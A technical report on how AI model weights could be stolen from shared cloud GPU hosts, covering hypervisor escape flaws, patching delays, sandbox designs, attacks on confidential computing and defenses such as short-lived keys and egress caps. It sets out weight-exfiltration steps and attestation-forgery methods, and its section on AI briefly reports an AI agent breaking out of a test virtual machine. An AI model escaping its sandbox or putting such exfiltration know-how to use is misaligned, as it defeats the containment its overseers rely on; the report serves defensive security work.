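An intruder who controls a host still has to find the model, read it, put it back together and copy it out. If the model is on that host, finding it may be easy, because an administrator can list the containers or virtual machines running there. If it is elsewhere, the intruder needs credentials that cover many nodes, like those Wiz found at DigitalOcean.

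Without confidential computing, the intruder may then be able to read GPU memory through the host's driver or, if a guest has the GPU, by taking over that guest. This is harder, because the intruder would probably have to change the guest's memory. Any weight files on the local disk may be easier to copy.

A large model may also be spread over several hosts. At one byte per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte. It needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice because the GPUs must also store data for the requests they are answering. If each host has eight GPUs, the model needs at least two hosts.

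Operators can give each GPU several complete layers of the model or a slice of every layer. An intruder who copies raw memory has to work out which method the operator used and join the pieces in the right order. The regular layout that Jain and colleagues describe makes this easier, and the serving program's configuration may record how the model was divided. The intruder also needs the model's design and the table it uses to turn text into numbers. Both are usually in small files stored with the weights.

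Copying the complete model from network storage avoids most of this work, because the files are already in order.

The intruder then has to move the data out. Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. A server that answers prompts normally sends much smaller amounts of text, so a transfer of this size should stand out if anyone is measuring outgoing traffic. An intruder can try to disguise the transfer as ordinary traffic. The agent at Hugging Face sent the output of its commands through the company's own API and datasets, but this was probably far less than a terabyte.

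No one appears to have publicly demonstrated every step on a large model. In the GPUBreach attack, Lin and colleagues copied a 7-billion-weight model that fitted on one GPU.

### How long would it take to leak a model?

Some attacks let an intruder read memory without controlling the host, but much more slowly. PwnEscape leaked about 32 bytes of host memory in each packet on Vercel's service. The Hacker News does not report how many packets a guest could send per second, so suppose that it could send 100,000. The leak would then carry 3.2 million bytes per second, and copying the one-terabyte model would take:

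1,000,000,000,000 ÷ (32 × 100,000) = 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days

This is a minimum because it assumes that every packet returns a new piece of the model. An attacker may have little control over which memory leaks. The model consists of about 31 billion pieces of 32 bytes, and if each packet returned one at random, the attacker would keep receiving pieces they already had. Collecting all *n* pieces at random takes about *n* × (ln *n* + 0.58) attempts, where ln is the natural logarithm. For this model, that is about 25 times the minimum number of packets, which would take roughly three months.

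Even this is optimistic, because many packets would return other programs' data, and the attacker would still have to put the pieces in order. In addition, the leak exposes the host's ordinary memory, while a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory.

The table compares this with VMScape, the processor side channel, and with faster ways to copy data. The GPUBreach figure assumes that copying a full terabyte would run at the same speed as the test on the smaller model.

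| Method | Bytes per second | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | 32 | About 990 years | 1 second |
| PwnEscape, at an assumed 100,000 packets per second | 3.2 million | At least 3.6 days | One packet |
| GPUBreach | About 160 million | Less than 2 hours | Almost instant |
| Network connection at 10 gigabits per second | 1.25 billion | About 13 minutes | Almost instant |

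The times for keys are also minimums, because an attacker who cannot aim the leak might have to search through many packets. But they need only one packet that contains the key, whereas copying the model this way requires at least 31 billion useful packets.

Slow leaks therefore threaten keys and access tokens much more than model weights, while fast access to GPU memory threatens the weights directly. A slow leak can still lead to the theft of a model if it exposes an access token for the storage where the model is kept. If the storage service accepts that token from a machine the attacker controls, the attacker can download the complete model at network speed.

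## How long do hosts stay exposed to a flaw?

A host is exposed to a flaw from the day it runs the faulty code until its operator installs a fix, which for a kernel usually means restarting the machine. The period before anyone knows of the flaw is usually the longest. Next comes the time between a private report and a fix, and then the time between the fix and its installation, which can be the most dangerous because attackers know where to look once the flaw is public.

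### Three periods for two KVM flaws

The Hacker News traces Januscape to a 2010 change by Linux developers. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives most of the dates for the flaw that exposed 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory.

| Event | Januscape | CVE-2026-99312 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw enters Linux | August 2010 | 2022 |
| Maintainers receive a private report | By June 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
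| Fix joins the main source code | 19 June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Fixed stable kernels come out | 4 July 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Researcher publishes the flaw | 6 July 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| DigitalOcean finishes patching | 14 July 2026 | By 19 November 2026 |

The first period lasted years for both flaws. No one has reported the use of CVE-2026-99312 outside research, but operators cannot check for past attempts because there is no guidance for detecting them. Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. The tools they used against VMware's ESXi may date from 16 months before VMware disclosed the flaws.

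The second period was short for CVE-2026-99312, since the maintainers merged a fix 12 days after they received the report. But most servers run an older, stable version of Linux, and developers have to copy each fix into it. For both flaws, the fixed stable versions came out 15 days after the fix was merged into the main source code. Anyone can read that code, so a skilled attacker could have studied the fix and worked out the flaw before most operators had a fixed version to install.

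Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package the kernel for their users, can get private warning of a flaw through a shared mailing list. The list limits this secrecy to 14 days, which reduces the chance of a leak but leaves distributions little time to test an update. Several distributions were not ready when Kim published Januscape at the end of its private period. Solar Designer (2026), who runs the list, reluctantly accepted a longer delay for one flaw in March because the people coordinating its disclosure had already agreed a publication date with many others.

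### How DigitalOcean patched its hosts

A live patch replaces faulty code in a running kernel, so the host does not have to restart. Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* describes how DigitalOcean used live patches against the Januscape flaw on most of its hosts. Several hundred hosts ran older kernels, so DigitalOcean moved customers' virtual machines off some of them and upgraded the empty hosts, and wrote a separate patch for the others. It had patched or upgraded every host eight days after the flaw became public.

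Moving the virtual machines requires spare servers. *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) describes the usual method at the cloud company Akamai, where most maintenance needs a restart. The provider moves virtual machines to a spare host that already has the new software, then updates the host they left, which can become the next spare. In a live migration, the virtual machine keeps running while the provider copies it across. This can still disturb a busy virtual machine, and DigitalOcean's *Live Migrations* says customers can get at least 10 minutes' warning and shift work elsewhere.

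DigitalOcean could not live patch the Safe RET flaw on AMD processors, so it had to restart about 1,600 hosts in 12 regions. Coordinated disclosure gave it advance notice, and Lisko reports that the company tested new kernels, moved customers' work and finished all the restarts before the flaw became public. DigitalOcean (2026) announced the completed update on 6 August, the date of AMD's bulletin.

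Advance notice therefore mattered more than the patching method. DigitalOcean restarted its AMD hosts without leaving them exposed to a published flaw. Its live patches for Januscape were faster, but some hosts were still exposed for up to eight days. The company says it confirmed no effect on customers in either case.

### OVHcloud's eleven days of restarts

The French provider OVHcloud received its Januscape alert the day after publication. *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026) describes in detail what followed on tens of thousands of hosts with about a million virtual machines. In an internal test, the public exploit crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes.

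OVHcloud added the fix to its own kernels and restarted nearly everything without waiting for customers to agree. It decided against live patches because a kernel that accepts them has to allow changes to its own code while it runs, which weakens some protections and makes an intrusion harder to detect. It also rejected turning off nested virtualization, because it could not tell which customers used it and needed it for live migration. Moving every virtual machine to a patched host would have taken months.

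It installed the new kernel on every host before the restarts began, so if an attacker crashed a host that was still waiting, the host would start again with the fix. This was a sensible precaution against the public exploit, which caused only crashes. It would not have helped against the version Kim withheld, which could take over a host without crashing it.

The company tried the procedure in Sydney first, where it had few hosts. It then concentrated on its cheaper virtual servers, since each host held hundreds of them and their owners were more likely to try the exploit. Where it could, it avoided restarting two hosts at once if both ran parts of the same customer's service. It also paused a round of restarts if too many hosts failed to return, with a limit of 15 in its densest regions and 5 elsewhere.

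Some customers' virtual machines did not start again, and forced restarts probably corrupted data on several others by interrupting disk writes. On the first night, about 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts failed to restart, often because of faulty memory or network hardware, and technicians had to repair them. OVHcloud finished on the eleventh day. Its fix had been ready on the first evening, so almost all of the delay came from restarting the machines safely.

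DigitalOcean finished only three days sooner, but that gap probably understates the advantage of live patches. Hosts that could take a live patch may have been protected well before the last old host was, and their customers avoided a restart.

### Waiting for someone else's update

Engineers at both companies could prepare their own kernels. A smaller provider often has to wait for its Linux distribution to release a fix. On 11 July, five days after the Januscape disclosure, Arnold listed fixes as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. Debian released a fix for its trixie version on 5 July, but The Hacker News reported that two older versions were still vulnerable.

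The same gap appeared in November. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* found that Debian's stable releases were still marked vulnerable three days after the flaw became public. Debian's *CVE-2026-74316*, a page about an unrelated flaw, shows that trixie's security updates later reached kernel 6.12.118, which contains the fix.

Operators of Talos Linux, a stripped-down system for Kubernetes, had a harder time patching Januscape because their kernel comes as part of a complete system image and they cannot update it separately. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")*, from a project that builds cloud platforms on Talos, warned that every current version was vulnerable. There was a public exploit but no fixed image. Cozystack advised operators to disable nested virtualization, which meant restarting each machine, one at a time.

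That advice did not always work. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* later explained that many physical servers ignored the setting because of how they boot. Some operators may have restarted every machine and wrongly believed they were safe. They could have caught this by checking whether nested virtualization was off after the restart. Talos 1.13.6 eventually supplied a fixed kernel, but operators on old releases had to upgrade through each intermediate version to reach it.

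### Why a GPU host is hard to restart

OVHcloud and DigitalOcean could move their most sensitive virtual machines to another host. Moving a virtual machine that uses a GPU is much harder. A hypervisor can copy a guest's ordinary memory while the guest runs, but it generally cannot copy the state of a GPU that the guest controls through pass-through. The provider may also have no free GPU server to move the guest to, because these servers are expensive and it wants to keep them rented.

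Large training jobs also make hosts harder to restart. The GPUs in a job regularly exchange results, so if one host stops, the others have to wait or stop too. The job then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Suppose a job uses 1,000 GPUs in 125 hosts and saves a checkpoint every hour. An unexpected restart would lose half an hour of work on average, or 500 GPU-hours. Restarting the hosts one at a time could interrupt the job 125 times.

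Saving a checkpoint and restarting all 125 hosts together would be better, but the provider needs the customer's help to choose the moment. Some hosts may also fail to restart, and the job might then have to wait for a repair or a spare server. At the rate OVHcloud saw on its first night, the chance of at least one of the 125 failing would be roughly 34% to 47%, though GPU servers could do better or worse.

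A service that answers users' prompts is easier to restart if it runs on several hosts, because the operator can send new requests to the others while one reloads the model. Updating the GPU driver is also disruptive, because it normally requires stopping every program that uses the GPU, even if the host's kernel stays the same.

An operator may therefore want to leave a long job running on a vulnerable host. This is less risky if one trusted customer uses the whole host, because no hostile tenant can attack it from another guest. It is a poor choice if the host also accepts code from other tenants.

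### How severity scores can delay an update

Many organisations use CVSS scores to decide which updates are urgent, so disagreement over a score can lengthen exposure. The kernel team gave CVE-2026-99312 a score of 8.8, which counts as high, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6, which counts as medium. A company that allows more time to patch medium flaws could leave a host exposed for weeks longer if it followed Red Hat's score.

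Red Hat scored the flaw lower than the kernel's team for two reasons. KBY Technologies reports that Red Hat considered the attack more complex. Under the CVSS formula, that difference alone would lower the score from 8.8 to 7.8. The rest of the gap comes from Red Hat's view that the flaw can only crash a host, which the DigitalOcean test contradicts.

KBY Technologies also notes that The Register, a technology news site, gave the flaw a score of 5.5 and called it modest, partly because an attack requires AMD hardware and nested virtualization. Those conditions reduce the number of vulnerable hosts, but the flaw is just as severe on a host that meets them. A provider can tell whether its own hosts do, since it knows which processors it uses and whether it has enabled nested virtualization.

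Januscape's severity scores also varied. Arnold reports that Canonical calculated 8.4 under version 4 of CVSS, while others published 7.8 and 8.8 under version 3 and 9.3 under version 4. Comparing scores without checking the version can make one flaw look like several. The US government's vulnerability database had no score when Januscape became public, so an operator who waited for one would have lost time.

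Even a single organisation can publish conflicting scores. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that GitHub had rated a flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, the program that runs Arrakis's microVMs, at 7.2 in its own database and 9.1 in the official CVE record. The two entries differed only in whether they listed the attack vector as "local" or "network".

On a shared server, a flaw's severity score is a less useful guide to urgency than whether a tenant can reach the faulty code and what the tenant could do with it. If a tenant could read or write the host's memory, the provider should treat the flaw as an emergency whatever its score.

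### Products that do not install the fix

A fix also has to reach products that include someone else's isolation software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how long this took for the five products they compared in May 2026. They first looked at how quickly the developers of the underlying software released fixes. For runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the typical gap between the public notice and the fix was zero days.

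That figure shows that the developers coordinate well, but not how long the second period of exposure lasted. They usually keep a flaw private until the fix is ready and then publish both together, so the gap is zero even if they took months to write the fix.

gVisor's developers follow a different practice. For its four most recent flaws, they released a fix between 165 and 458 days before the public notice. Operators who installed every new version had protection long before they knew they needed it. Those who waited for a CVE had no warning, although an attacker could have read the changes in the public code.

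The differences between products were much larger:

| Product | Isolation software | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Its own | No delay, because operators get its releases directly |
| Daytona, default installation | runc | Up to date |
| E2B, run by the customer | Firecracker | Version unchanged for 399 days; a possible escape flaw unfixed for at least 44 days |
| E2B, run by the company | Firecracker | Not public |
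| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Version unchanged for 471 days; a serious leak unfixed for at least 90 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun | Updated every one to three months; no published flaws to measure |

Arrakis specified one version of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and had not changed it since, although 12 newer releases had come out. The most serious flaw left unfixed could have allowed a full escape, but its fix had been available for only seven days. Arrakis was therefore exposed to published flaws for much less than the 471 days it had kept that version. The long freeze still matters because the product's normal process would not have brought in the next fix.

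A host's exposure can depend as much on the source of a package as on the product. Daytona's default installation uses Docker's runc package, which contained fixes for the three flaws of November 2025. An operator who installed Ubuntu's ordinary runc package would not have had them, because Ubuntu had marked them "Ignored — backport too intrusive" for that release.

Five products checked at one moment are too few to show how common these delays are. But Arrakis was behind on updates even though it uses a microVM, a stronger barrier than Daytona's ordinary containers, which were up to date. A customer should therefore ask a provider how it updates its isolation software, as well as which kind it uses.

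### What AI changes

AI can shorten the first period by finding old flaws faster. Yibelo's team found the first sign of PwnEscape within three days, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main model for studying the kernel's source code and exploring possible attacks. The team's software recorded ideas and failed experiments so that the work could continue over long sessions. People still led the research, chose where to look and decided what counted as evidence.

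AI also helped find the Xen flaws disclosed in November. It found Vghost too, a Linux flaw that can let a guest take over QEMU in certain configurations, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026). Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an AI agent broke out of a test virtual machine.

Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one exploitable flaw. AI may help them most after developers publish a fix, because the change shows where the mistake was. For Januscape and CVE-2026-99312, the fix was public for about two weeks before most operators could install it. That delay was easier to tolerate when few people had the skill to work out an attack from a small change in KVM.

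Defenders also gain, because each flaw they find and fix no longer works against updated hosts. Some of these mistakes had survived years of human review. Defenders can also work together. Yibelo says Vercel investigated PwnEscape, warned other providers and helped coordinate fixes before publication. Yibelo published the flaw on 15 October, about eight weeks after the team first found it, so providers that received the private warning had time to prepare.

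AI can also help write the fix, but fixes can introduce new flaws, so developers still need time to check them. One security fix created CVE-2026-99312, and the fix for Dirty Frag made Fragnesia possible. At OVHcloud, writing the fix took hours, while installing it took days. AI could help plan restarts and spot failures, but it cannot replace a faulty memory module or save the progress of a customer's training job without the customer's cooperation.

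Frequent discoveries could therefore overwhelm even a provider that handles each flaw well. Researchers published five ways to attack a Linux host from a guest between July and November 2026. A provider that was vulnerable to all five and took 11 days to deal with each would have had at least some hosts exposed to a published flaw for 55 days, more than a third of those five months. Levrard expects that OVHcloud will have to repeat its emergency procedure, and Lisko says DigitalOcean is trying to respond faster.

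In the near term, AI probably helps attackers more against operators who wait for packages or postpone restarts. It may make providers safer if they receive private warnings and can patch quickly, because they can remove old flaws before many attackers learn of them. How quickly a provider can patch GPU hosts depends on whether it has spare machines and an agreement with its customers about when it may interrupt their work.

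## Which protections still hold after one layer fails?

Fast patching does not help against a flaw nobody has reported yet, so a provider also has to plan for the failure of a layer it trusts. A second barrier is most useful if the same flaw cannot break both.

### After a kernel flaw: container, gVisor or microVM

In an ordinary container, a working exploit for an unpatched Linux kernel flaw such as Copy Fail can give an attacker control of the whole host. gVisor's substitute kernel may not pass the request that triggers the flaw to the host's kernel. In a container inside a microVM, the exploit gives the attacker control of only the guest's kernel, and they still need a way out of the virtual machine.

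The table shows several properties that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured in five products and that affect how strong these barriers are. The system-call columns describe the host process that runs each sandbox, which an attacker would control after breaking out of a guest or gVisor's substitute kernel. The last column counts escape flaws publicly disclosed in the isolation software in the two years to May 2026.

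| Product and isolation software | Kinds of system call made under heavy load | Kinds the filter permits | Host details leaked, out of 28 checks | Published escape flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 13 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 8 | Unknown, but 32 of 33 threads have a filter | 1 | 1 |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 25 | No filter | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
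| Daytona (runc container) | 62 | No filter | 10 | 4 |

System call filters can still protect the host after another layer fails. Firecracker's filter limits an attacker who has taken over its process to 55 kinds of system call to the host's kernel. Microsandbox also uses microVMs but sets no such limit on its process.

Daytona's results are worse than those of a carefully configured container. It always starts containers in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's system-call filter and AppArmor profile, and an operator would have to change Daytona's source code to restore them. With the three microVM products, an operator should be able to add the missing protections from outside, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov mostly inferred this from the source code and did not check that the products would still run with those protections added.

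The leaks exposed details about the host but not other tenants' data. Daytona revealed the processor model, total memory, exact kernel version and the disks' serial numbers. An attacker can use the kernel version to work out which published flaws to try. A disk's serial number stays the same for years, so an attacker with two accounts could use it to check whether both were on the same machine.

The flaw counts are harder to interpret. No one has published a flaw in libkrun, but it has no public programme of automated testing, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking. Both of Firecracker's escape flaws date from 2026. One let a guest write outside the permitted memory of the Firecracker process, and the other could let an attacker overwrite files on the host through a symbolic link. Neither had a public exploit that ran code on the host. The counts also exclude the Linux kernel,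 which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, more than 300 times as many as all five isolation programs combined.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov argue that a container is exposed to every one of those kernel flaws that an ordinary program can trigger, while gVisor is exposed to few of them. They also argue that a host-kernel flaw lets a guest escape from a microVM only if the program running the microVM also has a flaw, but two later discoveries contradict this. Januscape was in KVM and PwnEscape was in the host's networking code, and a guest could use either one to attack the host's kernel without a flaw in Firecracker or QEMU.

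No one appears to have published a careful test of one kernel exploit in all three designs. The published Dirty Frag test in Docker stopped at root inside the container, so it can't show how much protection a microVM would have added. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decided against replaying exploits because each test covers only one attack program and the design alone determines most of the results. That is reasonable for Copy Fail, since a microVM's kernel has its own page cache and corrupting that cache changes nothing on the host. But a test could still have revealed a mistake in how a product connects its guests to the host, which someone reasoning from the design alone would miss.

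A microVM therefore helps mainly by increasing the number of separate flaws an attacker needs. Copy Fail was enough to take over a Kubernetes node from a pod. From a container in a microVM, an attacker would have needed Copy Fail or a similar flaw to control the guest's kernel, and then a flaw like Januscape to reach the host. A customer who rents the whole microVM starts with root in the guest, so the inner container doesn't stop them. The container is more useful against an outsider who breaks into the customer's application.

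### How a GPU weakens these choices

A GPU makes it harder to keep either extra barrier. gVisor still protects the host from flaws in other parts of Linux, but not from flaws in the GPU commands it forwards to the host's driver.

A virtual machine with its own driver avoids that problem but needs pass-through or vGPU. Firecracker supports neither, so the provider has to run the virtual machine with a different program, often one that emulates more devices.

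| Design | What a flaw in the GPU driver gives an attacker | What still separates tenants | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host | Nothing | Host kernel, driver and container runtime |
| Container in gVisor | The host, if gVisor permits the faulty command | Nothing, once the driver has failed | Driver, and the software that sets up the container |
| Virtual machine with pass-through | The guest | Hypervisor and IOMMU | KVM, host networking and the GPU's firmware |
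| Virtual machine with vGPU | The guest, unless the host's vGPU software has the same flaw | Hypervisor and vGPU manager | The same, plus the vGPU manager |

Edera's *A Critical NVIDIA AI Vulnerability and The Principle of Isolation* describes another design, which puts NVIDIA's driver in its own isolated zone, away from the Kubernetes host, and connects the GPU to that zone by pass-through or as a hardware-supported share. The design does not use the Container Toolkit, so the toolkit's flaws do not apply. It also keeps the driver out of the host's kernel. But an attacker could still look for a flaw in the layer that separates the zones, so Edera's claim that the design prevents container escapes "entirely" is too strong.

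For most AI services, the best way to isolate tenants depends on the job. Code that an AI agent writes often needs no GPU and can run in a microVM with few devices. If a model fills a GPU, giving its virtual machine the whole card through pass-through wastes little capacity, because no other tenant could have used it. The choice is harder for a small model that needs only a fraction of a GPU, because the provider must either pay for idle hardware or trust software that several tenants share.

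### What confidential computing adds

All the designs above fail if the attacker reaches the host, because the host can normally read every guest's memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect a guest even then.

AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. With SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each guest's memory with a different key, which the hypervisor never receives. According to AMD, a hypervisor reading a guest's memory gets only encrypted bytes. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers, the small stores that hold the values in use, whenever the hypervisor takes over.

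Encryption alone would not stop a hostile host from damaging a guest's memory or swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a Reverse Map Table that records who owns each page and what they may do with it. A separate security processor on the chip sets up the table, and the hardware blocks changes that break its rules. Intel's TDX moves control of the guest's page tables from the hypervisor to trusted firmware.

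The weights also need protection on their way to the GPU and in its memory. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block the host from reading protected GPU memory, and the driver in the guest encrypts the data it sends to the GPU. A newer standard lets the guest check a device's identity and settings and then bind the device to itself. AMD says such a device can work directly in the guest's private memory, which could make transfers faster.

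### How attestation controls the key

Encrypted memory is of little use if a model's weights go to the wrong machine. Attestation lets the model's owner check the machine before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

When a confidential guest starts, the hardware calculates a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the guest's starting software. The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement and its own firmware version. The guest sends this report and a similar one from the GPU to the owner's key service. If the signatures, software and versions are acceptable, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only that guest can read.

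An owner can also use attestation to refuse hosts that have not installed a security fix. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware value that a patched processor of each generation should report. If a key service enforces these minimums, the owner doesn't have to trust the provider's claim that its servers are patched.

Encrypting a guest's memory and files should keep them unreadable to an attacker who gains root on the host through KVM or the GPU driver, as long as the host has no usable key. The attacker could still shut the guest down, since the host controls its processor time and power.

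Attackers still have other routes. Attestation shows which software started, but that software may contain a flaw. An attacker who takes over the serving program with a malicious request is inside the protected guest and can read the weights. The host can also still see how the guest uses shared hardware, so side channels remain. In *SNPeek*, its response to academic research on this problem, AMD said that SEV-SNP does not promise to stop the side channels the research described. AMD has added features to its Zen 5 processors that hide some of the information, and it advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

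The connection to the guest can also fail. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could divert such a connection, so that a client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems. For a model owner, the equivalent failure would be a key service that approves a genuine guest but sends the key to a compromised one.

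### Attacks that need access to the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. An attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

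The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer who sees those bytes repeat can learn about the underlying data. The researchers recovered cryptographic keys this way, including some that sign attestation reports. The machines were fully updated, so a key service that checked the firmware version would not have detected a problem.

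They then used a stolen signing key to run AI work without the protection of NVIDIA's confidential mode, while the checks reported that it was protected. This didn't require NVIDIA's GPU to fail, because the GPU's protection depends partly on the CPU it works with.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and requires both inserting a device into the server and controlling the operating system's kernel. A tenant who has escaped may control the kernel but can't insert a device into a server in the provider's building. An employee, a repair contractor or someone who handles the server before delivery might be able to.

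A remote attacker could still benefit from someone else's physical access. In principle, an attacker could buy a server, extract its signing key at home and use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. A key service that accepts any valid Intel or AMD processor might then release the weights to that machine. The owner of the weights can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that the provider has registered and by requiring separate proof that the request comes from the right workload.

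Intel and AMD did not plan to release fixes for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. NVIDIA appears to have announced no fix of its own. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which covers a different flaw, says that an attack requiring physical access falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model, although AMD released extra protections for that flaw anyway.

Physical attacks have since become cheaper. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a device that drops some writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. Intel's and AMD's encryption doesn't detect this, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

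On Intel TDX, the researchers used the missing writes to take control of a guest's page tables. In TDX's default mode, they could switch on another guest's debugging feature and read its memory, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. They also forged the measurement of a guest they controlled, so it passed attestation as a trusted one. Intel's stronger integrity mode would block the attack on another customer's guest but not the forgery. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest through software.

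De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that physical attacks matter because customers buy confidential computing partly to protect their data from the provider. This is a fair criticism of excluding physical attacks, but it matters less for the threat from other tenants, who rarely have physical access to the server.

### Attacks that need only control of the host

Mior and Skyfall, which researchers published in November 2026, are more relevant to an escape because they work through software. Both affect AMD's SEV-SNP.

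Mior attacks the Reverse Map Table while the security processor is setting it up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that a team at ETH Zurich redirected some of the processor's writes to a graphics card, so part of the real table never received its protections. The security processor did not detect the problem, and the hypervisor could then change the table's rules.

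The team used this to turn on debugging for a protected guest and then read and change its memory. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, an AMD Zen 5 processor. In another test, the team gave a malicious guest the measurement of a harmless one, which made the malicious guest's attestation reports false. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be vulnerable but has not tested them.

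An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. A tenant who has escaped would have difficulty getting control of the BIOS, because root on the host does not necessarily allow them to install altered firmware. They would also have to restart the server for the firmware to take effect, which would stop every guest, and then wait for the victim's guest to start again on the same machine.

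Skyfall works without control of the BIOS. A team from ETH Zurich and Google found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, part of the guest's saved state stays in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to how AMD's processors predict where data is in the cache. The processors use a short code calculated from the data's address, and different addresses can share a code, which an attacker can exploit to read data that the processor should have kept from them.

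The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test guest. To make this easier, they changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to catch the right moment, which the team says they could do with an existing technique for running a guest one step at a time. Skyfall can also read some of the guest's memory, but in a much more limited way than Mior, so it mainly threatens keys. A disk key may still be all an attacker needs if the weights are on the host's disk.

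| Attack | Physical access | Control of the host's software | Could a tenant who has escaped use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Yes | Operating system kernel | Not without help from someone at the server |
| DDRop | Yes, once | Hypervisor and BIOS | Not without help from someone at the server |
| Mior | No | Hypervisor and BIOS | Only if they can also change the BIOS |
| Skyfall | No | Hypervisor | Yes, on an unpatched host |

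AMD treated these two attacks as in scope. It lists security-processor firmware for Mior and processor microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server makers must then produce their own BIOS updates, and each provider must install them, so some hosts will probably stay exposed well into 2027.

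Before Mior, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a software attacker could read and write a protected guest's memory and forge its attestation by changing how data moves around the chip. AMD released fixes for most server processors in November and December 2025, but they did not address the separate flaw that Mior uses. *StackWarp* (2026) describes another software attack, which changes where a protected guest's program keeps its working data.

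*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by researchers behind Mior and *FABRICKED*, suggests that the two share a cause. AMD designed its chips' internal connections when everyone trusted the BIOS and the hypervisor to configure them. SEV-SNP no longer trusts either one, but both can still change some settings that its security depends on. The researchers doubt that anyone could test every combination of these settings, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

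Choosing Intel might not avoid the problem. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in the same month as Mior and Skyfall. The article covers more than 200 flaws from the two companies, and some of the fixes were not yet available.

Confidential computing is still worth having as one more barrier against an attacker who escapes, though it needs regular updates. An attacker with root on the host can read an ordinary guest's memory, but reading a protected guest's memory also takes an unpatched flaw in the processor or its firmware. The attacks published so far are harder to carry out than reading ordinary memory. None of the four is known to have exposed weights in a GPU's memory directly, although an attacker who could change the guest's memory, as Mior allows, could probably take over the guest and use its GPU.

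### Limiting what an intruder can take

A provider can also limit what an intruder gains from a break-in. These measures matter most if they depend on systems outside the host, because an intruder with root can change any rule the host itself enforces.

**Short-lived keys.** A serving program needs the key to the stored weights only while it loads them. The key service can withdraw access after loading, so an intruder who breaks in later can't use the host's identity to download the complete model. The service can also raise an alarm if a host already serving a model requests the key again.

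An expiry time alone is not enough, because a token that lasts 15 minutes gives an intruder time to download a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection. The storage service should also reject the token if it comes from any machine other than the one it was issued to. The intruder then has to bring the data through the compromised host, where the provider can watch for it. Replacing a key after a theft does not protect a copy of the weights that the intruder has already decrypted.

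**Encrypted storage.** If the host unlocks its whole disk when it starts, an intruder who has escaped sees every file unencrypted. Ordinary disk encryption would therefore not have helped against the first Container Toolkit flaw, which gave an attacker read access to the host's file system. Encrypting the weight files with a separate key kept off the disk would have made them unreadable to that attacker, at least until they gained further access. No form of storage encryption protects the decrypted weights in memory.

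**Limits on outgoing data.** Since a chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights, the provider can cap how much a host sends. Suppose a host produces 20,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for all its users, at about four bytes each. That is 80,000 bytes per second. If the provider allows ten times as much, to leave room for busy periods and other traffic, copying one terabyte would take:

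1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 800,000 = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days

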